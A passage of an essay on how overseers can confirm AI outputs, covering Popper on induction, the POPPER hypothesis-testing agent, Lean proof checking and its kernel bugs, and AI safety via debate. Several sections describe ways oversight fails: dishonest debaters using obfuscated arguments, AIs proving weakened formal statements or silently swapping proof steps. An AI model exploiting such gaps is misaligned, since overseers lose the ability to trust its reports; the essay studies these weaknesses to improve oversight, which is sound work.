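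False objections put an upper limit on how many critics are useful. If each of ten critics independently rejects 10% of correct outputs, and one rejection is enough to discard an output, about 65% of correct outputs will be discarded. A judge can reduce this loss if they can recognise bad objections and dismiss them.

### Popper's case against probability

Popper had several arguments for refusing to call scientific theories probable. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) sets out one of them, that a universal law has a probability of zero before any evidence comes in. A law covers infinitely many cases and could fail in any of them, so Popper concluded that the probability of it holding in all of them is zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies this initial probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and since the result is always zero, no evidence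 could make the law more probable.

He later added an argument that works even if the starting probability is above zero. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) restates it. Suppose two generalisations G and G′ both imply the evidence E. Then P(E | G) and P(E | G′) are both 1, so E raises both probabilities by the same factor, and

P(G | E) / P(G′ | E) = P(G) / P(G′).

Programs C and D are such a pair. They differ only in whether they treat 2100 as a leap year, so test results for earlier dates can't favour C over D, however many dates a tester tries.

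The third argument is the most surprising. Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, argued that evidence never gives inductive support, even when it raises a hypothesis's probability. Let *h* be "the program is correct" and *e* be "it passed review", and measure support by the rise in probability:

s(h, e) = P(h | e) − P(h).

Logically, *h* is equivalent to "*h* or *e*" together with "*h* or not *e*". The support for *h* is the sum of the support for these two parts, which works out as

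s(h or e, e) = 1 − P(h or e)

s(h or not e, e) = −(1 − P(e))(1 − P(h | e)).

A pass never lowers the probability of "the program is correct or it passed". It also never raises the probability of "the program is correct or it did not pass", which amounts to "if it passed, it is correct". With the illustrative critic and p = 0.8, a pass raises the probability of correctness by 12.3 percentage points, from 80% to 92.3%. The probability of the first statement rises by 14 points, and that of the second falls by 1.7.

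The first part follows from *e* by logic alone, since anything that passed is either correct or passed. Popper and Miller took the second part to be everything in *h* that goes beyond the evidence. Because the evidence always counts against that part, they concluded that all probabilistic support is purely deductive.

The algebra is right, but its interpretation is disputed. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, replied that support for something the evidence implies is not the same as purely deductive support. Deduction either guarantees a conclusion or doesn't, whereas the 14 points are a matter of degree. He constructed two cases with the same logical relations and the same loss of 0.2 in the second part. The evidence raises the hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 in one case and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.6 in the other, a difference that logic alone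 cannot account for.

Other critics deny that the second part captures what goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* calls this weakness decisive. Most consequences of a hypothesis follow from neither part alone. For example, "the program handles February 1900 correctly" follows from the program's being correct, but not from "correct or passed" or from "correct or did not pass". If nobody tried that date, the claim goes beyond the evidence, and a pass can still make it more probable.

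Popper and Miller replied in 1987 that examples like this fail to show positive support where hypothesis and evidence share no consequences. That is true, but the critics had not claimed otherwise. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) accepts Popper and Miller's argument as an objection to Bayesian inference and offers a non-Bayesian calculus in which, for some hypotheses, evidence does support the disputed part.

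An overseer can use the 92% without settling this debate. Popper distinguished the probability of a hypothesis from the probability of an event, and an AI's writing a correct program is an event whose frequency people can measure. The claim that the program is correct also covers only finitely many cases. If the program accepts dates from the year 1 to the year 9999, there are about 13 trillion possible pairs, which is far too many to test but still finite, so the argument from zero probability does not apply. The argument about C and D still holds, because tests that both programs pass cannot distinguish them. Programs like D make up the blind spot *b*, and an audit that checks a sample of programs by other means, such as reading the leap-year rule, can estimate how common they are.

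The reply works for outputs that come from a large and fairly stable population, as most AI outputs do, but not for a newly proposed law of nature, which belongs to no population with a known error rate. It also doesn't answer Miller's complaint that we cannot deduce anything about a particular program from a frequency.

### A system named POPPER

AI systems already apply this kind of reasoning to scientific hypotheses. POPPER, the system from *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, tests claims such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system) against the null hypothesis that the gene has no such effect. One agent proposes a consequence of the null hypothesis that data could contradict, for example that the gene's activity does not correlate with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. This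 agent is given the structure of the data tables but not the data, so it cannot choose a test to fit the results. A separate check discards tests that are not relevant enough to the main claim. Another agent then writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value.

POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect to gain, and her chance of finishing with ten dollars or more is at most one in ten, even if she bets her winnings again on each new test and stops whenever she likes. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and declares the hypothesis validated if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false positives. With α = 0.1, the product must reach 10.

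The conversion rule is e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1, and the ZAP70 example fits κ = ½. The first test, of physical interactions between proteins, gave a p-value of 1 and so an e-value of 0.5. The second, of correlated gene activity, gave 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth, of rare genetic variants, gave 0.00047 and took the product to 30.78, well past the threshold. (That figure implies that the failed third test halved the product, as a p-value of 1 would have done.)

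The researchers tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, which has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on 20 hypotheses about genes and interleukin-2. They made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. In the table, a false positive is a false hypothesis that POPPER validated.

| Version | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | True hypotheses validated, DiscoveryBench | True hypotheses validated, interleukin-2 |
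|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| Fisher's older method in place of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |

The full system stayed close to its 10% limit. On the interleukin-2 hypotheses it did about as well as nine computational biologists and worked 9.7 times faster, although a group that small could not have revealed a modest difference. With the weaker Haiku model, the same mathematics did not protect against false approvals, because the guarantee holds only if the agents choose relevant tests and calculate valid p-values. Haiku validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses and 83.5% of the true ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that a hypothesis was true.

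Even when the full system validates a hypothesis, the chance that it is true depends on how many of the proposed hypotheses are true. If one in five is true, the DiscoveryBench rates imply that only about 61% of the validated ones are true, not the 90% that a false-positive rate of 10% might suggest.

The researchers attributed 35.9% of POPPER's failures to misread p-values and 28.1% to ineffective tests. In another 17.2%, the test did not bear on the main claim as the logic required. The relevance check seems too lenient to prevent all such mismatches, because it rated 85% of a sample of tests strongly relevant, while human raters passed 77%.

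The experiment also doesn't test whether POPPER mistakes association for regulation. Shuffling a column destroys every real association, so the false hypotheses were false because the data contained only noise. In real biology, a gene can be associated with a protein without regulating it, because something else affects both. Fa and Culjak describe a case where POPPER found a significant genetic association in one type of white blood cell and wrongly treated it as evidence of regulation. POPPER has so far only analysed existing databases, they note, and they want agents to design new experiments that would tell such explanations apart. In Mayo's terms, POPPER tests severely for noise but much less severely for this kind of mistake.

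Popper wanted scientists to try to refute the hypothesis they had proposed, and he gave it credit for surviving. POPPER instead tries to refute the null hypothesis, and a successful refutation counts as support for the proposed hypothesis. If the null hypothesis survives, the proposed one remains unvalidated. This is closer to Mayo, who infers that a claim is false when it fails a test it would very probably have passed if it were true.

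An overseer could use the same method on a program by taking "this program is faulty" as the null hypothesis. A clean report from the illustrative critic is three times as probable if the program is correct, so it has an e-value of 3. Three independent clean reports have a combined e-value of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is above the 10 needed to approve at most 10% of faulty programs. Approving at most 1% requires an e-value of 100, which five reports exceed with 243. But if the critics all miss the faults in the same 5% of faulty programs, their reports are not independent, and slightly more than 5% of faulty programs will get five clean reports.

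## The view that it depends on what kind of claim the output makes

On the third view, whether people can confirm an output depends on what it claims and on what the AI supplies with it. For example, anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing a critic's detection rate.

Popper worked out the logic behind this view in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where he compared universal statements with existential ones, which are claims that something of a certain kind exists. One white raven verifies "there is a white raven", but no search can refute it, because there may be a white raven somewhere nobody has looked. The negation, "there is no white raven", is a universal statement like the one about swans, so one white raven refutes it and no search can verify it. Popper pointed out that laws of nature can take this negative form. The conservation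 of energy, for example, becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine".

One valid critique establishes that an output has a fault, because this is an existential claim. A critic who finds no fault has not established the universal negative that the output has none, since the search may have missed one.

However, Popper's argument assumes that there are unlimited places to search. He treated a claim such as "nobody now alive is taller than eight feet" differently, because in principle someone could measure everyone. So it matters how many places a fault could be in, and this varies a great deal between AI outputs.

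| Output | Example | What a successful check establishes | What remains open to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness | 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051 | The whole claim | Whether it answers the question that somebody asked |
| A claim about a finite set | A leap-year function is right for every year from 1 to 9999 | The whole claim, if the check covers every case | The list of right answers |
| A theorem with a formal proof | The function is right for every year, without limit | That the formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement, the axioms and the checker |
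| A program tested on samples | The date program gave right answers for a million pairs | The answers for those pairs | All the other pairs |
| An open-ended judgement | Advice to study one protein rather than another | Some of the facts behind the advice | The advice itself |

### Claims that come with a witness

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. At any point where the determinant is not zero, the map can be undone nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

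In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped to find a map that refutes this in three dimensions. Terence Tao explains it on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the variables renamed, the map takes (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Readers can check that the three points share an image with school arithmetic. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0 as required. Checking the determinant takes longer by hand, but computer algebra does it at once.

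The conjecture had by then survived 87 years of criticism and was still false, which the strict view holds is always possible. The refutation doesn't depend on such a record. Readers can accept it without knowing how hard Fable tried or how many maps failed first, and without trusting the person who explains the result. Tao remarks that more than a thousand terms of the determinant have to cancel, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map. His post gives the number as 1,299, but his formula for it comes to 1,329. The error doesn't affect the counterexample, which doesn't rest on his commentary.

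The day after the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the result with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture in two dimensions is a different claim, which the map does not settle and which remains open.

### Checking everything and checking a sample

The date program accepts years from 1 to 9999, so a tester can run its leap-year function on all 9,999 years and compare the results with a list from the calendar. This would reveal the errors in program A at the year 100, program B at 400, and program D at 2100. If the function matches the whole list, a critic has no untried year left to suggest, but could still question the list or how the rest of the program uses the function.

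Mathematicians have used complete checks of this kind on much harder objects. A polytope is a solid with flat sides, in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. The Hirsch conjecture was that a polytope with *n* sides in *d* dimensions has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart, so it exactly meets this limit. Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture in 2010 with a polytope whose diameter slightly exceeds the limit.

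*A Formal Disproof of Hirsch Conjecture* checks counterexamples of this type in 20 and 23 dimensions by calculation. It presents an algorithm that works out the full network of corners and edges, proves the algorithm correct in the proof assistant Coq, and runs it there to compute the diameters. Because the calculation covers every corner, it rules out any path short enough to satisfy the conjecture.

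A tester who treats the date program as a whole cannot run every pair of dates and has to choose a sample. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can reveal the bugs in a program but can never establish that it has none. Testing every possible input is an exception, but few useful programs have few enough inputs for that. For other programs, passing the tests is evidence, in Mayo's sense, against the kinds of fault that the sample would probably have exposed.

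### How a proof checker works

A proof can cover cases that nobody will ever run. Every year falls into one of four groups: years divisible by 400, those divisible by 100 but not 400, those divisible by 4 but not 100, and all others. If someone shows that the program's leap-year function agrees with the calendar rule within each group, then the function is right for every year, including years far beyond 9999. A critic has only four parts of the argument to inspect.

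A proof gives a way around the asymmetry Popper described. "The function is right for every year" is a universal statement, but "there is a proof that the function is right for every year" is an existential one, and producing the proof establishes it. Although the claim covers infinitely many years, the proof has finitely many steps, so a critic can examine them all.

Proof checkers do this mechanically. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A user, or an AI, first writes the statement in Lean's language, often using definitions from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. They then write a proof, which Lean expands into an object that spells out every step. A small program called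 the kernel accepts this object only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results by one of Lean's rules. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that fills a gap in an unfinished proof, so a finished proof must not contain it. The check doesn't require any understanding of why the proof works, and it is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

No single polytope can refute the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. After Santos's counterexample to the original Hirsch conjecture, mathematicians asked whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* at least bounds the diameter of every polytope. For any one polytope, some polynomial is large enough, so a refutation has to prove that for every polynomial, some polytope has a diameter that exceeds it. John Watkins called claims of this form "all-and-some" statements, and a single observation can neither verify nor refute one.

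Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, recalls leading an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. OpenAI published a disproof on 24 November 2026. That week the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, who had not read the proof, wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." An AI had told Huiberts that the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number that would take about ten billion billion digits to write out. So although this counterexample and the Jacobian one are both refutations, people can inspect only the Jacobian one directly and must rely on a proof for this one.

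Most AI mathematics is of the second type. Of 372 results that OpenAI had released that October, only 21% were counterexamples, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). According to the repository's notes, quoted in Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, some of the unformalised results "could have issues". OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none had come with Lean code.

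### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Suppose an AI proves in Lean that a program meets its specification, which says that every year divisible by four is a leap year. The proof is correct, but the program wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Lean's kernel only checks the proof against the formal statement, so it can't detect that the specification differs from what the person who asked for the program wanted.

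The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

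That mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement weaker, or trivially true, is more dangerous because it makes the statement easier to prove. An AI that searches for any proof the kernel accepts will benefit from such mistakes, whether or not it intends to.

Buzzard reports that among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file states only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "Lean" next to a title could easily assume that it did.

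Buzzard's post prompted a check of one website's 26 Lean files. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six different kernels accepted every file, but that thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. A seventh kernel would have accepted the files too, so someone had to read the pages and files side by side to find the discrepancies.

An expert can usually read them easily, in Buzzard's experience, but not always. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose ordinary proof fills thousands of journal pages. Just to know what the formal version states, a reader must trust about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the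 theorem from them.

This is Mayo's kind of argument. If a definition were wrong, the theorem would probably be false and the proof would have failed, so the proof is a severe test of the definitions. But it is severe only for mistakes that would make the theorem false, and a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would pass.

A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, reply that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They separate two tasks for an AI that are often confused. The first is to find any proof that the kernel accepts,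 given a theorem that somebody has already stated correctly in Lean. The second is to translate a whole text faithfully, including each step of its argument. Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the AI may have replaced a bad step with a good one without flagging the change.

The magazine's phrase can therefore be right about the theorem but not the paper. If the formal statement is faithful, the equations do blow up, even if the paper has faults. But the kernel's check doesn't show a student that the paper correctly explains why they blow up, or show an overseer that the AI's stated reasoning was sound.

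Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. No automatic translator can therefore be perfect, but a mathematician could still read two lines of Lean and notice the zero.

### The fallibilist reply

A fallibilist, who holds that people can be mistaken about anything, will say that checking a proof only replaces the guess that the proof is correct with guesses that the checker works, that its rules are sound and that its definitions capture the right ideas.

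The first guess failed in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition. This let through a proof of a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week earlier. Checkers can also miss the same errors for the same reason, as critics can. A third checker, lean4lean, had the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design.

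Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught every one. That is fairly good evidence that a second checker helps, although these were bugs that people had gone looking for, not false theorems that anyone had believed.

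*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a newer checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under human supervision. Lean's older kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Breitner, who supervised the work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

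The rules of logic are also open to criticism. Some philosophers hold that a few logical laws are beyond criticism, because any argument against them would have to use them. Miller was willing to refute an absurd rule by using it, but he refutes a more tempting one, affirming the consequent, without using that rule or any other. The rule infers P from "if P then Q" and Q. Someone who thinks the Amazon is the greatest river in every respect can accept both that it carries the most water and that, if it is not the longest river, it still carries the most water. By the rule, it would follow that the Amazon is not the longest river, which they deny. Nobody has found such a counterexample to the rules that Lean uses, but for Miller they remain conjectures.

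Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's in London, made the most interesting case, about definitions. His *Proofs and Refutations*, which appeared as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964, is a dialogue between a teacher and a class about Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8, 12 and 6, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher proves the formula, and a student then produces a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so the sum is 4.

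Some of the class say the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron and change the definition to exclude it, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". He preferred to find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube and make its hidden assumption a condition of the theorem. The proof had not established what the class first thought, but they could use it to find the missing condition. Popper's schema fits this well, with the refined concept of a polyhedron as part of the new problem, P₂.

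Lean could not have settled the dispute, because stating Euler's formula in Lean requires a definition of a polyhedron, and the class disagreed about that definition. No sound checker would accept a proof if the definition allowed the hollow cube. If the definition excluded it, a proof would pass, but a critic could still object that the theorem leaves out solids it ought to cover.

The fallibilist is right that a checked proof is open to criticism, and the Collatz case shows that this matters in practice. That doesn't reduce the proof to the level of a program that has passed a million tests. An overseer with test results for program D doesn't know which untried dates might fail. With a checked proof that the leap-year function is right, she can dismiss every objection of the form "but nobody tried 2100". Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with the statement, the axioms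 or the checker. The statement may be only a few lines long, and thousands of other theorems depend on the same axioms and checker, so many people have a reason to look for errors in them.

Miller would add that the conclusion is no more secure than the axioms it came from. That is true, but doubt about the axioms of arithmetic would extend far beyond a date program.

### Outputs that have no checker

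Suppose an AI advises a laboratory to spend two years on one protein as a drug target and to drop another. A critic can check whether the cited papers exist and can repeat the statistical analysis. But no single result would verify or refute the advice. If the project fails, the advice may still have been good when the AI gave it, and if the project succeeds, the other protein might have done better.

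*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out research and ranks the ways of checking their results. Formal verifiers come first, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical experiments. Human judgement and the opinion of a model are near the bottom. Even physical evidence needs interpretation. An automated laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of new materials, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, used GPT-4 to evaluate its results, but GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

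Many research systems also fail to supply what a critic would need. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new.

An overseer can make the advice easier to check by asking for it in pieces. The AI might supply a proof for a mathematical step, a program that reruns the analysis, and the passage in each paper that supports a factual claim. She can then check each piece by the method that suits it. She will still have to assess the judgement that this protein is a better use of two years of work than the other one. The AI can support that judgement only with arguments, which another AI can try to answer.

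## The view that an answer the best critic cannot defeat is correct

If an AI tries to rebut the argument for the protein and fails, either the argument is sound or the AI argued badly. The most hopeful case for criticism, which comes from the theory of debate, assumes that the AI always makes the best objection anyone could make. If that objection fails, all the others would fail too.

An output has no fault if no objection to it succeeds. That is a universal statement, and it covers more objections than anyone could list. Write W(y) = 1 if objection *y* would succeed and W(y) = 0 if it would fail. Then

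W(y) = 0 for every *y* exactly when W(y*) = 0,

where *y** is an objection that succeeds if any objection does. An ordinary critic tries some *y* and learns only about that one. A perfect critic tries *y**, so a single failure settles the universal statement. Because the objection may itself be mistaken, the defender of the output must be able to reply, the critic must be able to answer the reply, and so on, and both of them have to play perfectly.

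### Perfect play in front of a weak judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a theorem of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The two debaters have unlimited computing power.

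The table shows how a judge of this kind can settle harder questions as the debate gets longer. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Arrangement | When the answer to question *q* is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decides alone | H(q) | P |
| An AI offers something for the judge to check | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An AI offers something and a critic objects once | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
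| Defender and critic alternate for a polynomial number of turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

"Somebody can write a correct date program" has the form in the third row, since it means there is a program *x* that gives the right count for every pair of dates *y*. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which side wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both play perfectly.

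Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play produces the right answer in a polynomial number of statements. Their proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form shown in the last row. The defender picks a value for each ∃, the critic picks one for each ∀, and H evaluates the result. The defender can always win if the formula is true, and the critic can always win if it is false.

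The judge hears only one of the possible lines of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to a novice watching experts play Go. The novice cannot tell whether a move is good but can count the score at the end, and if both players play perfectly, the score shows who had the winning position.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei offered the theorem in "AI safety via debate" as an analogy and did not expect real AIs to solve every problem in PSPACE. For actual debates, they relied on the further claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they thought only experiments could show where it holds.

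### A false total for 1,024 payments

A simple game, adapted from their method for counting prime numbers, shows how a judge can settle a large question by checking one small fact. A defender claims that 1,024 pension payments total $1,000,000, when they total $999,000. The judge has no time to add them up. The defender must give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to $1,000,000. At least one of them must be false, because two true subtotals would add up to $999,000.

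The critic picks one half, and the defender must split that subtotal in the same way. If the critic picks a false half every time, the defender is left with a false subtotal for 512 payments, then for 256, and so on. After 10 steps, one payment remains, with a false amount, and the judge looks it up.

Four payments of $300, $500, $200 and $700 total $1,700. A defender who claims $1,800 might give subtotals of $800 and $1,000. The critic picks the second half, which actually totals $900. The defender splits the $1,000 into $300 and $700, the critic picks the $300, and the judge finds that the payment was $200.

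If the original total is true, the defender can give true subtotals at every step, and the critic will never reach a false amount. So with perfect play, a total survives only if it is correct, and the judge does ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions. Each further step doubles the length of the list the game can handle. The debaters would need 100 steps to settle how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and the judge would test a single number, although that range contains more than 10³⁰ numbers.

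But the critic has to pick a false half every time. Suppose the defender puts the whole error into one payment, so that at each step one half is false and the other is true. A critic that picks at random has a chance of

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

of reaching the false payment, which is no better than picking a payment from the list at random. To have a 90% chance of exposing the error, the two sides would have to play 2,357 games. The judge would do better to look up all 1,024 payments.

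### Faults that nobody can locate

A critic may know that the total is false without knowing which half is false, for example if the bank's records show that only $999,000 left the account. With 1,024 payments, the critic can find the false half by adding them up, but it can't add up 10³⁰ numbers. It can then say only that there is an error somewhere, and its choices of which half to challenge are no better than random.

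In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that human debaters could create this situation on purpose. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who did not know the answers. Dishonest debaters found various tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers introduced a form of cross-examination. They wanted each debater to leave behind a copy that the opponent could question later, and that would not know which part of the argument was now in dispute.

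They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has a great many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can prove that it has prime factors by running a reliable test. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a critic who could always tell which could use that ability to factor the number. They call the example simplistic because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. The physics arguments were harder to recognise.

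To make such an argument, a dishonest debater starts with a claim that is probably true if the dishonest answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The debater supports this claim with another of the same kind, then repeats the step. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost any answer.

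If a judge rejects any argument that the critic insists is flawed, a dishonest critic can get sound arguments rejected. Sound arguments can be long, but if an argument has 1,000 steps and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Whether a long argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees much the same thing. One side says a flaw is unlikely, the other says it is likely, and nearly every step that anyone checks is right.

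Irving, who had hired Barnes at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that this helps a liar, because the liar can point out that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to say where it is. He said there was still no good solution. Elsewhere he has written that most later experiments on oversight were too weak to detect the problem, so their failure to find it is not reassuring.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can do much less than the PSPACE theorem suggested. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, in which one prover writes out a single argument and the judge checks it using random choices. An expert can often have good reasons from experience to be 90% sure of an answer, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

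### Repairs to the rules

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras made the first repair in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They limited the debaters' computing time and proved that, for some problems, the debater who argues for the correct answer still has the higher expected payoff. The method is "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the judge and the honest debater. It works for the pension payments because a critic can add up 1,024 numbers and so always knows which half is false.

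It does not help when the full argument is too long for the debaters. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how this can happen even when an AI reaches its answer quickly. The AI may use concepts that people don't have, and its reasoning may take far too many steps to write out in terms people could judge. The debaters then have to break the question into parts and explore only some of them, which is where obfuscated arguments arise.

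The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 for questions of this kind. A prover breaks the claim into sub-claims, and an estimator assigns a probability to each, so the estimator doesn't have to identify which sub-claim is false. The method works only if the argument is stable, meaning that a few small errors in the sub-claims would not overturn the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates stability with a claim that is true if most of the published papers in a field are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the defender says 66 of them are sound and supportive. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers can be sound and supportive, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a bad one, and ten such checks have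 about a 95% chance. But if the defender says only 50 of the 99 papers are sound and supportive, one bad paper is enough to overturn the claim. A random check may then have only a 2% chance of finding it, and the critic may have to read all 50.

Li and colleagues build this difference into the rules of a new protocol, which they published in October 2026:

1. The defender answers the question and breaks it into sub-claims, saying which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on how the sub-claims determine the answer.
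2. The critic calculates how sensitive the answer is to errors in the sub-claims. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the defender breaks that one down in turn.
4. After a fixed number of levels, a human judges the sub-claim that remains.

The critic gives each sub-claim *i* a weight tᵢ of zero or more, such that any set of errors that would overturn the answer has a total weight of at least 1. It uses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ, which is called the fractional block sensitivity, and picks sub-claim *i* with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the defender's answer is false, correcting the false sub-claims would overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1 and the critic picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

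In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Over *d* levels, one game exposes a false answer with

P(caught) ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

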